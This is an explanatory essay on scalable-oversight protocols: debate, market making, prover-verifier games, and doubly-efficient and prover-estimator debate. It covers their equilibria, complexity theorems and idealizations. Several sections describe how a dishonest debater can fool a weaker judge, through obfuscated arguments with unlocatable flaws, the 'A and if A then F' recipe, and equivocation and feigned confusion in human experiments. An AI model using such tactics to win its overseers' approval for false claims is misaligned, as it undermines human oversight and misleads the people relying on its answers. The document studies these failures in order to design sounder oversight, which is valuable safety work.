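# Debate, Market-Making and Prover-Verifier Oversight Under Real-World Frictions

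## The three proposals and the equilibria they rely on

Scalable oversight is the study of how people, or weaker AI models, can supervise an AI system that is better than they are at the task. Developers commonly train a model by having people grade its outputs and rewarding those that get good grades, which works as long as the graders can tell good work from bad. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) treats the difficulty as one of resources, where an overseer who cannot reproduce a computation needs a way to justify trusting its result that takes much less effort than the computation did.

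Debate (2018), market making (2020) and prover-verifier games (2021) each propose closing this gap with a game in which capable models try to sway a weaker judge. In each case, the designers argue that honest play wins under the rules they chose.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a model that drafts legal contracts. Every passage matters, because misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions, but it is too expensive to have an expert read a whole contract to produce one training label. A debate between two models can reduce how much the judge has to check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes one model that writes a large change to a program and another that criticizes it. The critic claims that a certain function returns a wrong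 value. The first model traces through the function, and the critic disputes a single call to a software library. The first model cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the production system runs a different version, which the judge can settle by looking up the version number.

Game-playing programs show that such training can go far beyond human skill. No person could have told AlphaZero, DeepMind's Go program, what to play next, but people can easily tell who has won a finished game. The analogy has a weak point, since the rules of Go determine the winner, while the winner of a debate is whoever the judge prefers.

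### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, gave these rules:

1. Two models see the same question.
2. Each states an answer, possibly the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who said the most true and useful things.
5. One model's win is the other's loss (the game is "zero-sum"), and each learns to maximize its chance of winning.

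*AI Safety via Debate* uses the example of choosing where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, Bob wins. She would also lose if she switched to Hawaii partway through, because Bali was a good enough reply to her original answer. This rule is harsh compared with ordinary conversation, but it keeps the debate to a single thread, so the judge never hears about Bali's beaches or Alaska's pleasant summers.

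Unlike opposing lawyers, the debaters choose what to defend, so neither has to lie. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues say this is an empirical question, and that the claim may hold in some settings and fail in others. After training, users can stop at step 2 and take the answer.

### Market making

Evan Hubinger's 2020 post *AI safety via market making* keeps the human judge and replaces the debaters with a predictor, M, and an arguer, Adv. For a yes-or-no question the procedure runs as follows:

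1. The predictor estimates the probability that the judge will say yes at the end.
2. The arguer, which can query the predictor, produces the argument that will move this estimate furthest, in either direction.
3. The predictor reads the argument and revises its estimate. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the estimates stop changing or the rounds run out.
4. The judge reads all the arguments and answers, and the predictor learns from that answer.

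In an example with invented numbers, the question is "Is Bali a better choice than Alaska?" and the predictor starts at 80 percent. The arguer raises the passport objection, and the estimate drops to 10. The arguer then mentions the expedited service, which answers its own objection, and the estimate rises to 85, where no further argument can change it. A well-trained predictor would have started at 85 because it would have learned that the passport objection has an answer. The developers deploy only the predictor.

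The survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) classifies market-making as a variant of debate, and the two share a weakness that Hubinger concedes. The predictor forecasts what the judge will believe after hearing everything. If a false argument persuades the judge and no rebuttal changes the judge's mind, the correct forecast is a false belief. Market-making also needs a myopic arguer, one that maximizes only the current step's reward, because an arguer that plans ahead can get more reward by releasing its information in small pieces.

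Strictly speaking, this may not be a game. One commenter under the post pointed out that the arguer's choice changes the situation it faces next, but its reward does not depend on that change, so neither the standard single-learner model nor the standard two-player model fits. Another worry in the same thread is that the estimates may never settle, which would happen if the arguer could find something that shifts the judge away from every answer.

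### Prover-verifier games

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) adapts the interactive proof from complexity theory, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a limited but trusted verifier. The paper uses neural networks for both roles.

1. The prover and the verifier receive the same problem, which has a yes-or-no answer.
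2. The prover sends one message.
3. The verifier reads it and gives a probability for yes.
4. The verifier's penalty is −log of the probability it gave to the correct answer. The prover's penalty is −log of the probability the verifier gave to yes, whatever the truth.

Suppose the question is whether an image contains a blue plus sign. If it does, the prover sends the coordinates, and the verifier checks them and accepts. If it doesn't, the prover sends the coordinates of the most plus-like patch, and a well-trained verifier checks them and rejects. The same incentives therefore lead the prover to help the verifier when the answer is yes and to try to mislead it when the answer is no.

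The verifier in a prover-verifier game has to learn how to check answers by training on problems whose answers the trainers already know. Debate is attractive for questions that nobody can answer yet because its judge needs neither this training nor an answer key.

### Completeness and soundness

Such a game works if it has two properties, completeness and soundness. **Completeness** means that a player defending a true claim can get it accepted, and **soundness** means that no player can get a false claim accepted, except with small probability. Either is trivial to achieve alone, since a judge can guarantee soundness by rejecting every claim or completeness by accepting every claim. Anil and colleagues restate these properties in terms of classification. Some prover must be able to bring the verifier to perfect recall (no false negatives), and no prover may be able to make its precision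 less than perfect (no false positives).

When judges or players behave randomly, the definitions need probability thresholds. In the 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues set a completeness level c above one half and a soundness level s below one half. If the claim is true, the honest Alice must get it accepted with probability at least c, whatever strategy Bob uses. If it is false, the honest Bob must keep the probability of acceptance at or below s, whatever strategy Alice uses. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict pushes both kinds of error towards zero.

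Both properties concern only the verdict on the claim. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* distinguishes honesty about the assessed claim from the safety of the whole interaction, because messages that earn a correct verdict can also have other effects. Market making has no direct counterpart to either property, because its target is the judge's settled opinion. A counterpart would require the further assumption that this opinion settles on the truth.

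### Nash, Stackelberg and dominant strategies

An equilibrium is a set of strategies that the players have no reason to leave, but this idea has more than one precise definition. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) includes a small game in which the definitions give different results. One player picks a row, the other picks a column, and each cell gives the row player's payoff first.

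| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

A **dominant strategy** is best whatever the other player does. Up is dominant for the row player, who gets 1 instead of 0 against Left and 3 instead of 2 against Right. The column player has no dominant strategy, because Left is better against Up and Right is better against Down.

In a **Nash equilibrium** no player gains by deviating alone. The only one here is Up and Left, with payoffs of 1 each.

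In a **Stackelberg equilibrium**, one player, the leader, commits first, and the other, the follower, sees the commitment and gives a best response. If the row player can bind itself to Down, the column player answers Right and the payoffs are 2 and 1. This is not a Nash equilibrium, since the row player would get 3 by switching back to Up. It lasts only because the commitment is binding; the column player would not believe a mere announcement of Down. The outcome also depends on who leads. If the column player commits first, its best choice is Left, and the payoffs are again 1 and 1.

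Conitzer also points out that Nash and Stackelberg strategies coincide in two-player zero-sum games where players may randomize. The distinction still matters in debate, which is zero-sum, because the difficulty of finding the strategy may differ even when the payoffs agree. In prover-estimator debate, introduced in 2025 and corrected in 2026, the honest Bob needs a strategy that takes not much more computation than Alice's. The proof constructs this strategy by repeatedly playing Alice against herself. That is possible only once her strategy is fixed, so Alice has to lead, whereas a dominant strategy for Bob could be specified without knowing hers.

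### Why a trainer should care

The players cannot simply be placed at an equilibrium. They start out playing badly and change together, and each one's reward at any moment depends on how the other is playing.

If honesty is dominant, an honest player does at least as well as a dishonest one against every opponent, including one halfway through its own training. If honesty is only part of a Nash equilibrium, this is guaranteed only when the other player is already playing its equilibrium strategy. Under a Stackelberg guarantee, the follower has to find a new best response each time the leader changes. Partly for this reason, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) designed a protocol with dominant strategies in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. They say that training towards such equilibria is much more stable and tractable than training towards Stackelberg ones, which is plausible, but it is a claim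 about practice in a paper of proofs. Even when honesty is dominant, the reward gives no push towards it until the critic is competent, because a liar and an honest debater both win every time against a critic that catches nothing.

The order of play can matter a great deal in prover-verifier games. Anil and colleagues analyzed eight versions, which differ in who fixes a strategy first and when the problem is revealed. In five of them, reaching an equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for a complete and sound protocol.

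A verifier that sees the problem before choosing its strategy can adopt the constant answer that happens to be right, and it learns nothing about checking. A different failure occurs if the prover commits to a strategy first and the problem comes last. Suppose the answer is yes for half of the problems. If the prover's messages reveal nothing, the verifier can only guess at 50 percent, and the prover's average penalty is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If the messages reveal the truth, the prover's penalty is zero when the answer is yes and infinite when it is no. The prover therefore does best by committing to uninformative messages, a failure that Anil and colleagues call "flood-the-zone", after the disinformation tactic.

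When the prover and verifier commit simultaneously, every complete and sound protocol is a Nash equilibrium, but there is also a bad equilibrium in which the verifier ignores all messages and the prover has no reason to make them useful. The equilibria are exactly the complete and sound protocols only when the verifier commits first, before the problem appears.

Even this result is limited, because it assumes that some verifier rule makes no errors. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) notes that protocols with zero soundness error reach only the class NP, roughly the problems whose solutions are easy to check, so much of the power of interaction comes from tolerating a few errors. For problems with randomness, the paper also constructs a case where being a verifier-led Stackelberg equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid protocol. By contrast, *Mitigating Legibility Tax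 with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proves that in its own game, where translator models present a solver's answers to the verifier, every verifier-led equilibrium is complete, sound and faithful to the solver's answer.

### What perfect debaters could settle

The best-known theorem about debate concerns the hardest questions debate could answer if both sides played perfectly. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm H, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q.

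A judge who answers alone, by computing H(q), can handle the class P. A judge who checks evidence x supplied by one model can handle NP: the answer is yes if there is an x for which H(q, x) accepts. Now add a critic. Alice wins if she has a statement x such that for every reply y the judge still accepts, which logicians write as ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" and takes in a class of problems believed to be larger. If the number of turns may itself grow polynomially with the length of the question, the result is the class PSPACE:

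**Theorem (Irving, Christiano and Amodei).** *For any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate of polynomially many steps gives the right answer.*

The proof is short. Every PSPACE problem can be written as such an alternating formula, which is a textbook result, and a debate plays out the formula move by move. The converse also holds, so *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as an equality: debates of polynomial length with polynomial-time judges decide exactly the problems in PSPACE.

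PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is deciding whether Black can force a win in a game of Go with a limit on the number of moves. A computer can try one line of play, note who won, then back up and try the next, reusing the same memory. This takes little memory but far too much time, since a hundred moves with two hundred options each make about 10^230 possible games.

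Alice and Bob debate the position by playing it out. Alice says that Black wins and takes Black, Bob takes White, and the judge checks that the moves are legal and counts the score at the end. The judge sees only one of 10^230 possible games, but that game is good evidence because each side picked its strongest move at every turn. If two beginners had played, a win for Black would be very weak evidence about the position.

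Counting primes is an arithmetic example of the same thing. Suppose Alice claims that there are 7 primes up to 16, when there are 6. She must split her count, so she claims 4 up to 8 and 3 from 9 to 16. Bob challenges the second half. She splits it into 1 from 9 to 12 and 2 from 13 to 16, and Bob challenges the second part. She then claims 1 in {13, 14} and 1 in {15, 16}. Bob challenges the last pair, and she has to name a prime in it, so she says 15. The judge has to check only three additions and one factorization, 15 = 3 × 5. This takes about four challenges for 16 numbers, and would take about 64 for all numbers of up to 64 binary digits.

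### Why two players, and what they must compute

Complexity theorists have known since the early 1990s that a single prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of anything in PSPACE. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain in the 2023 paper why debate still needs an opponent. The single-prover methods require a mathematically precise task, with the actual code of the check, but human judgment is a black box that one can only query. Those theorems fail when the computation contains a black box, while competition between provers still works.

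Market making seems to handle a smaller class of problems than debate. A commenter on Hubinger's post put it at NP, using the example of adding up a list of numbers when the judge can only add two at a time. In a debate, Alice states the sums of the two halves and Bob picks the half he disputes. They then repeat this on that half, so a thousand numbers take about ten rounds. In market making, the judge has no reason to believe the arguer's figure for half the list, so the arguer needs something like a thousand arguments. Hubinger replied that the arguer could cite the predictor's own forecasts for the two halves. If the predictor is right about single numbers, it then has to be right about pairs, and so on up to the whole list, because otherwise the arguer could gain by exposing the error. The commenter objected that this works because half a list is a simpler case than the whole list. Where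 nothing marks one question as simpler than another, errors can support each other. For example, a predictor could accept that 8 − 5 = 2 because 2 + 5 = 8, and that 2 + 5 = 8 because 8 − 5 = 2. The objection seems right for most questions outside mathematics.

The theorem keeps the judge's work light but can require an enormous amount of computation from the debaters. Bob has to know which half has the wrong count in order to challenge it, and the best method Irving and colleagues cite for counting primes of up to n binary digits takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps. For 64 digits that is about four billion steps, which a computer can manage, but for 300 digits it is infeasible. In general, the honest player may have to carry out exponentially many steps. Li and colleagues note that finding the flawed part of an argument may be far harder than writing the argument was, which makes obfuscated arguments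 possible. These are false arguments whose flaw neither side can feasibly locate. Irving and colleagues never expected practical systems to solve all of PSPACE, and offered the theorem as an analogy to show that the judge's weakness need not be the limiting factor.

### The idealizations

These arguments rely on several assumptions that don't hold in practice, including unlimited computing power. Each assumption leaves out a friction, a real-world limit such as the cost of taking part or a fixed number of rounds.

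Irving and colleagues mention that their theorem treats judges as limited but free of error. Classical interactive proofs do the same, and *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) stresses how much this assumption hides, because a check that takes an algorithm almost no computation can still be too hard for a tired or inexpert person. Debaters may hold far more evidence than the judge as long as they can truthfully reveal any disputed piece of it, but two models cannot usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody ever uncovers the coin. Finally, the players have to reach the equilibrium. In its safety argument, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) separates the claim that the model has become good at the game from the claim that good play implies honesty.

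| Idealization | Debate | Market making | Prover-verifier games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited compute | Yes, for both debaters | Yes: the arguer always finds the argument that moves the forecast most | Usually, for the prover; the verifier is limited |
| Free participation | Yes: statements and judging cost nothing | Yes: arguments and judging cost nothing | Yes: messages and checks cost nothing |
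| Common access to the evidence | Yes: both debaters see the question and can show the judge any disputed piece | Yes, for predictor and arguer; the judge relies on the arguments | Yes: prover and verifier see the same problem |
| Error-free judge | Yes | Needed for true answers; forecasting alone needs only a predictable judge | Yes: some available checking rule makes no errors |
| Enough rounds | Yes: the number grows with the question | Yes: until the forecasts settle | No: one message, so the claim needs a short checkable proof |
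| Players reach the equilibrium | Yes: optimal play by both sides | Yes: a resting point, which may not exist | Yes: a Stackelberg equilibrium led by the verifier |

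## Limited computing power and arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Two copies of one trained model are equally strong, but neither can carry out the exponentially long computation that the PSPACE theorem may require of an honest Bob. A debater can therefore use little computation to tell a lie that its opponent lacks the computing power to refute.

Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020). They concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, a judge can trust debate only on problems in the class MA. MA is roughly NP with a checker that may use random numbers and occasionally err, so someone must be able to write down a complete argument of manageable length. Most complexity theorists believe PSPACE is far larger than MA.

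### The factoring example

It is much easier to show that a number is composite than to find its factors. If x is prime and a is not a multiple of x, then a^(x−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by x. If x = 15 and a = 2, then 2^14 is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4. This shows that 15 is composite without revealing its factors, 3 and 5. The Miller-Rabin test refines this idea and works quickly on numbers with hundreds of digits. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for an ordinary computer to factor the product of two large random primes, and RSA encryption depends on this.

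Suppose that x is such a product and Alice claims that it is prime.

1. Alice divides the numbers from 2 up to √x into q intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor of x.
2. Bob picks an interval to challenge.
3. Alice splits it into q smaller intervals and makes the same claim about each. Bob picks again.
4. After d rounds of splitting, a single number is left, and the judge divides x by it.

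Only the smaller of the two primes lies below √x, so exactly one of Alice's first q claims is false. Exactly one of the next q claims, which divide up that claim's interval, is false too, and the same holds at every further level. If Bob could pick the false claim every time, he would factor x. Both debaters can run Miller-Rabin, so both know that one of the claims is false. Neither can find it, but Alice doesn't need to, because she only has to write "no factor here" q times.

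Bob has to guess, so he picks the false interval with probability 1/q in each round and catches the lie with probability 1/q^d. With ten intervals and six rounds, this is one in a million, and Bob would need about 700,000 debates to have an even chance of catching Alice once. For the 2,048-bit numbers common in RSA, with ten intervals per round, d is about 308 and the chance is about 10^−308. Changing q doesn't help, because q^d is always roughly the number of candidate factors.

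A better protocol would not solve Bob's problem in general. Li and colleagues proved that when all q^d final claims must hold, a protocol that asks the judge m questions can tell a true argument from a false one with an advantage of at most m/q^d. This limit holds even if an honest Bob and the judge can see the whole tree of claims, as long as they treat human judgment as a black box.

The judge also has no good rule for such cases. If the judge accepts any argument in which nobody can locate a flaw, Alice's lie is accepted and soundness fails. If Bob can win just by insisting that there is a flaw somewhere, he can defeat any long true argument the same way, and completeness fails. Checking individual steps rarely helps the judge tell an obfuscated argument from a true one, because almost every step in the obfuscated argument is correct.

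Barnes and Christiano don't think the factoring argument would fool anyone, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is hard, so the failure to produce a factor means little. They worry more about a general recipe for defending a false claim F. The dishonest debater chooses a related statement A that is about 50 percent likely to be true, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". If A is false, only the first assertion is false, because an if-then statement with a false premise counts as true in logic. If A is true, only the second is false. The debater doesn't know which case holds, and can split each assertion again in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, and exactly one is false.

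### The human debates of 2019 and 2020

Debates between people made the problem prominent. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes experiments at OpenAI in the second half of 2019 in which human experts stood in for capable models. The questions came from the book *Thinking Physics*. One was whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. An honest debater defended the right answer and a dishonest one defended a worse answer. The goal was for judges to choose correctly more than 90 percent of the time after at most ten minutes with the transcript.

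Free-form debates fell short of this, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour. Dishonest debaters ignored questions or pretended not to understand them. The team therefore made each debater state a few short claims, and each new round dealt with a single disputed claim from the round before. Dishonest debaters then relied mainly on ambiguity. One argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone, whose displacement does increase, or the ice plus the air, which is what the conclusion needs. The debater could switch meanings depending on which step was attacked.

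The fix was cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent saved at the time of the original statement. The copy doesn't know how the debate continued, so it can't choose whichever meaning suits the later argument. People can't be copied, so the researchers used teammates who had seen only the earlier part of the debate, or let debaters replay the debate from the disputed statement.

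By 2020, Barnes and Christiano had added several other rules. Debaters gave up a small part of their score to choose the next branch, which stopped them from circling forever. Debaters also stated probabilities and were scored on their accuracy. Without that scoring rule, a debater who claims 99.99 percent certainty wins 98 out of 100 debates against one who correctly says 98 percent. Judges were now online workers who had answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and at least one easy physics question incorrectly, so that they were attentive but not already able to solve the problems.

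These rules dealt with the tricks they were designed for, but dishonest debaters could still make large arguments with a small flaw that neither side could locate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later stressed that this kind of obfuscation had emerged naturally in the experiments, which makes it harder to dismiss as a cryptographic curiosity. Irving and others had raised the theoretical possibility years earlier, but the experiments showed that people could build such arguments about icebergs, toy trains and a ball on a string, and apparently for every physics question the team was studying. In the examples the team published, the only evident way to find the mistake was to check every node of the argument.

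The earlier fixes fail here because they depend on the honest debater knowing where to look for the flaw. Cross-examination holds the opponent to one meaning of each claim, but making a claim about an interval clear doesn't make it easier to check. Paying to choose a branch doesn't help a debater who doesn't know which one to choose. Scoring probabilities helps only a little, because the honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong. In one honest argument, the widest disagreement over a final claim was about 100 percent against 96 percent, and the judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident to favour the honest side.

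The team also could not find a way to ban obfuscated arguments by their appearance. Obfuscated arguments are long and a single error can invalidate them, but the same was true of the honest arguments, which had about 30 nodes with less than half of the tree written out, and an error in many of those nodes would have been fatal. Obfuscated arguments also don't follow the reasoning anyone would use to reach the conclusion, but honest arguments often don't either, because experts often rely on intuition from solving many problems and have to construct a different argument for a layperson. An expert might well suspect an opponent's way of splitting up a problem but be unable to justify the suspicion to the judge.

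This evidence has been influential, but it is limited. Barnes and Christiano reported no success rate for obfuscated arguments, and they had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws. The tactic was also less clearly useful in free-form debates, where a dishonest debater has many other ways to cause confusion. The experiments show that skilled people can construct these arguments outside cryptography, but they don't show how often a trained model would.

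A later proposal tried to test whether Alice could know what she claims. In the factoring case, Bob picks two primes, multiplies them, and asks a fresh copy of Alice about the factors of the result. If the copy claims that an interval contains no factors when Bob knows it does, he has shown that it claims things it doesn't know. The 2024 post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes this idea and gives a counterexample. Bob needs test questions that look just like the real ones and whose answers he secretly knows, but for some puzzles built on cryptographic hash functions, nobody can efficiently produce such a question together with its answer. A commenter also pointed out that the copy could reply "I don't know". One of the researchers agreed that they had no useful way to formalize when ignorance about one problem counts as evidence about another.

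### Writing the whole argument out

Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by forbidding Alice to assert anything that she hasn't broken down into steps a person could check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with an agreed set of instructions, some of which call for human judgment, and use this protocol:

1. Alice writes out every step of following the instructions, including her prediction of what a person would say wherever they call for judgment.
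2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, and to the earlier lines it depends on.
3. The judge reads only those lines and checks the step, asking a person if necessary. Alice wins if it is correct.

Bob can now find any error by redoing each step in the transcript. If the instructions are to run Miller-Rabin, Alice has to write out a few thousand multiplications per round, and Bob can check them. If the instructions are to try every possible divisor, Alice would need about 10^308 lines for an RSA number, so she can't make the argument.

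**Theorem (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras).** *Suppose that instructions with T steps settle a question, and that each request for human judgment has length at most l. Then there is a debate that the honest side always wins, however much computation the other side uses. The honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps, the judge needs on the order of l log T, and the number of human judgments does not grow with T.*

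"Doubly efficient" means that the honest debater and the judge both have limited work to do. The result also covers questions for which Alice must first find a solution, as long as extensive human checking could verify it. During training, only the judge's questions go to real people. The debaters use their own predictions of human judgment, which the theorem assumes are accurate. After training, the debate still runs, but without people, and users trust Alice's answer unless Bob objects.

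People don't all give the same answer, so the paper also treats each human judgment as random, as if the judge asked a randomly chosen person. One example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice estimates the probability that a person would say a given study has a clear methodological flaw. Suppose her estimate is 75 percent. Each debater then supplies a random number between 0 and 1, and they add the two and drop any whole part. With 0.62 and 0.71, the result is 0.33, which is below 0.75, so the transcript records "flawed" and the review continues without that study. Neither debater can steer the outcome if the other's number is random. Bob can stop the debate at any step to dispute Alice's probability. The judge then asks many people and compares the share who see a flaw with her 75 percent.

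In this version, small errors in the probabilities must have little effect on the final result. If each probability shifts by at most a small amount, the chance of a final "yes" can shift by at most K times that amount. An average over a population easily meets this condition, because a few wrong answers hardly change it. A test of whether an odd number of people said yes fails the condition, because changing a single answer reverses the result.

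| | Fixed human answers | Random human answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest debater's work** | order of T log T | order of K²T log T |
| **Judge's work** | order of l log T | order of K² + l log T |
| **Human judgments** | constant | order of K² |
| **Honest side wins with probability** | 1 | at least 3/5 |
| **Limit on the dishonest side's work** | none | none |

The savings disappear once K reaches about √T, because the judge then needs about as many answers as there are steps. Even for small K, a constant number of judgments can still be large. With K = 1, the constants in the published protocol imply about 20 million human judgments for one disputed step. These constants were chosen to make the proof work, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers to trust the different ones in the version they checked with the proof assistant Lean, but the theorem is still not an estimate of a labelling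 budget.

### What the debaters give up

In the original debate, Alice and Bob could focus on one part of an argument without anyone writing out the whole argument. The dispute over a large program ended with a question about a library version, and Alice never had to explain the rest of the code. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that under doubly-efficient debate, she would have to document how and why every piece of the program works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

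How much computing power this takes depends on how much longer the human-checkable argument is than the model's own reasoning. Suppose a model solves a problem in 10,000 steps that people can't judge, and each takes another 10,000 steps to explain. The full argument then has 100 million steps. If Alice could write her own 10,000 steps, let Bob choose one, and explain only that one, the debate would need 20,000. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes this two-level protocol and shows that it fails. Alice's first 10,000 steps can contain claims that neither debater can evaluate, like her claims about intervals, so Bob again doesn't know which to choose.

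In terms of the earlier tree of claims, doubly-efficient debate can work with one human judgment, but Li and colleagues note that the debaters' work is still on the order of q^d. A commenter suggested much the same approach in 2020, with both debaters writing out their full arguments and quoting from each other's. Barnes and Christiano replied that this works, and is close to how they would run debate in practice, but that it reaches only the complexity class MA. They think this excludes a lot, because experts are often justified in being 90 percent confident of something without being able to write down an argument in a reasonable time that a layperson could check step by step. A model that has learned good heuristics from data would often be in the same position.

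If every step has to be available for checking anyway, the second debater may be unnecessary. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate assumes two equally able models, one of them truthful. Doubly-efficient debate doesn't assume equal ability, since the liar may be far stronger, but it still needs one honest debater. Their alternative uses a single prover and spot checks, and it works when the result would stay the same even if a small fraction of the human answers were wrong. If the result can tolerate errors in any 1 percent of the answers, the verifier needs to check on the order of a hundred, at least against a prover limited to polynomial time. For computations in which every answer matters, they cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such single-prover method works in general, since the verifier would have to check every answer. Doubly-efficient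 debate can handle those cases when human answers are fixed, because Bob does the searching. Prover-estimator debate tries to restore zooming in as well, but only for arguments that don't depend too heavily on a few subclaims.

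## Debate protocols that demand error-tolerant arguments

In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, again states only a few subclaims at a time, and the debate continues with one of them until it reaches something a person can judge. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, whereas in the original debate he had to find the false one. Alice then has to show that his estimates are wrong.

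Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a code change that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. A reviewer can be fairly sure that the function contains bugs without being able to identify one, and so can honestly offer only a probability that it does. The programmer may not know where the bugs are either.

### How the game works

The rules fix two numbers in advance: d, the number of times Alice splits a claim, and ρ, which limits how easily errors in the subclaims can overturn the claim above them.

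1. Alice says whether the main claim is true. Bob gives a probability that it is, and a random draw comes out "true" with that probability. Alice receives a small payment if the draw matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right. She also splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim. He may let it depend on whether the earlier subclaims are true, so his numbers settle how likely every combination of answers is.
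4. A random draw picks one combination according to Bob's numbers, and an agreed rule turns it into a verdict on the current claim, 1 for true and 0 for false. If Alice said "too low", she receives the verdict minus Bob's earlier probability. If she said "too high", she receives the opposite amount, and if she said "about right", she receives nothing.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim. Steps 2 to 5 repeat until she has made d splits.
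6. Alice says once more which way Bob is wrong, and a person judges the last claim. This judgment takes the place of the random draw.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The payments grow by a factor of ρ with each stage, and only the last reaches full size.

Step 4 tests whether Bob's probabilities are consistent. Suppose he gave the claim a probability of 30 percent, but his probabilities for the subclaims imply 80 percent. If Alice said "too low", she gains half a point on average, before the scaling.

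### A flaw that neither debater can find

Suppose Alice defends a false claim by splitting it into ten subclaims that must all hold. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which, as with the intervals in the factoring example.

Bob gives the main claim a 0 percent chance of being true and each of its ten subclaims 90 percent. These forecasts are consistent if he expects exactly one subclaim to be false and considers each equally likely to be the false one. In the protocol, he gives the first subclaim a probability of 9/10. If it is drawn as true, he gives the second 8/9, and so on down to 0 for the last if the other nine are true. Once a subclaim is drawn as false, he gives the rest a probability of 1. Every draw then contains exactly one false subclaim, so the main claim comes out false, as he predicted, and Alice gains nothing in step 4.

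Alice now has to pick a subclaim and say whether Bob's estimate is too low or too high. Nine times in ten the subclaim is true, and his 90 percent was too low by 0.1. Otherwise it is false, and he was too high by 0.9. If she always says "too low", she earns 9 × 0.1 − 0.9 = 0 on average over ten picks, and always saying "too high" earns her the same. Splitting the subclaims again doesn't help, since Bob can give each of ten smaller parts 99 percent. In the original debate she profited because Bob didn't know where the flaw was, but here she earns nothing on average unless she knows where it is herself.

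Real arguments are less tidy than ten equally suspicious subclaims, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues need a general way to produce Bob's numbers. They start from a forecast that treats all 2^q combinations of answers as equally likely. If Alice has any way of telling this forecast from the truth, they adjust the forecast to remove that advantage, then look for another. Each adjustment makes measurable progress, so the process ends after a limited number of steps, and the resulting Bob needs only a limited number of calls to Alice. Bob may still not know where the flaw is, but Alice can't compute its location from his numbers either.

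This procedure can't be run in practice, because each adjustment compares Bob's forecast with the true answers, which may take exponential computation to find. The proof shows that a suitable Bob of modest size exists, but finding him would still require training.

It also assumes that Bob can use any ability Alice has. A commenter on the 2025 post asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the protocol needs Bob to know what Alice knows. He thinks this holds if they are similar models and Bob can see Alice's reasoning or context, but fails if Alice is a stronger or very different model.

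### What the 2026 version corrected

An honest Alice has the opposite problem, because Bob can deny a true claim outright while being only slightly wrong about each subclaim, which leaves her only small errors to point out. She is therefore sure of a reward only if small errors about the subclaims cannot add up to a large error about the claim, a condition Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stability.

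The first version, from June 2025, required the error to shrink from the subclaims to the main claim. In Brown-Cohen and Irving's example, someone who believes each subclaim with 90 percent probability should believe the main claim with about 95 percent. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in that version's main theorem, and the correction changed how they measure Bob's mistakes.

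Suppose a claim rests on the majority of five reports, all of which are right, and Bob gives each a 10 percent chance of being wrong. If he treats the errors as independent, he gives the majority a 0.9 percent chance of being wrong. If he thinks all five copied the same source, that chance is 10 percent. The worst case for Alice is that Bob expects either no report or exactly three to be wrong, with every set of three equally likely. He then gives the majority a 16.7 percent chance of being wrong, although he still gives each report only a 10 percent chance.

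The first definition limited Bob's error on each subclaim given any answers to the earlier ones. That excluded forecasts in which the errors occur together, so a majority vote seemed to shrink a 10 percent error to less than 1 percent. The corrected definition limits only Bob's error in the overall probability of each subclaim. Alice now also uses these overall probabilities to decide which subclaim to challenge. A split is stable with constant ρ if Bob's numbers produce the wrong verdict with probability at most ρε whenever his overall probability for every subclaim is within ε of the truth. For the five reports, ρ is 5/3.

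Measured this way, errors never shrink, because Bob can always forecast that all the relevant subclaims fail together. This makes ρ at least 1 for any claim that depends on its subclaims. The corrected protocol lets errors grow by a factor of ρ at each level, and the growing payments compensate for this.

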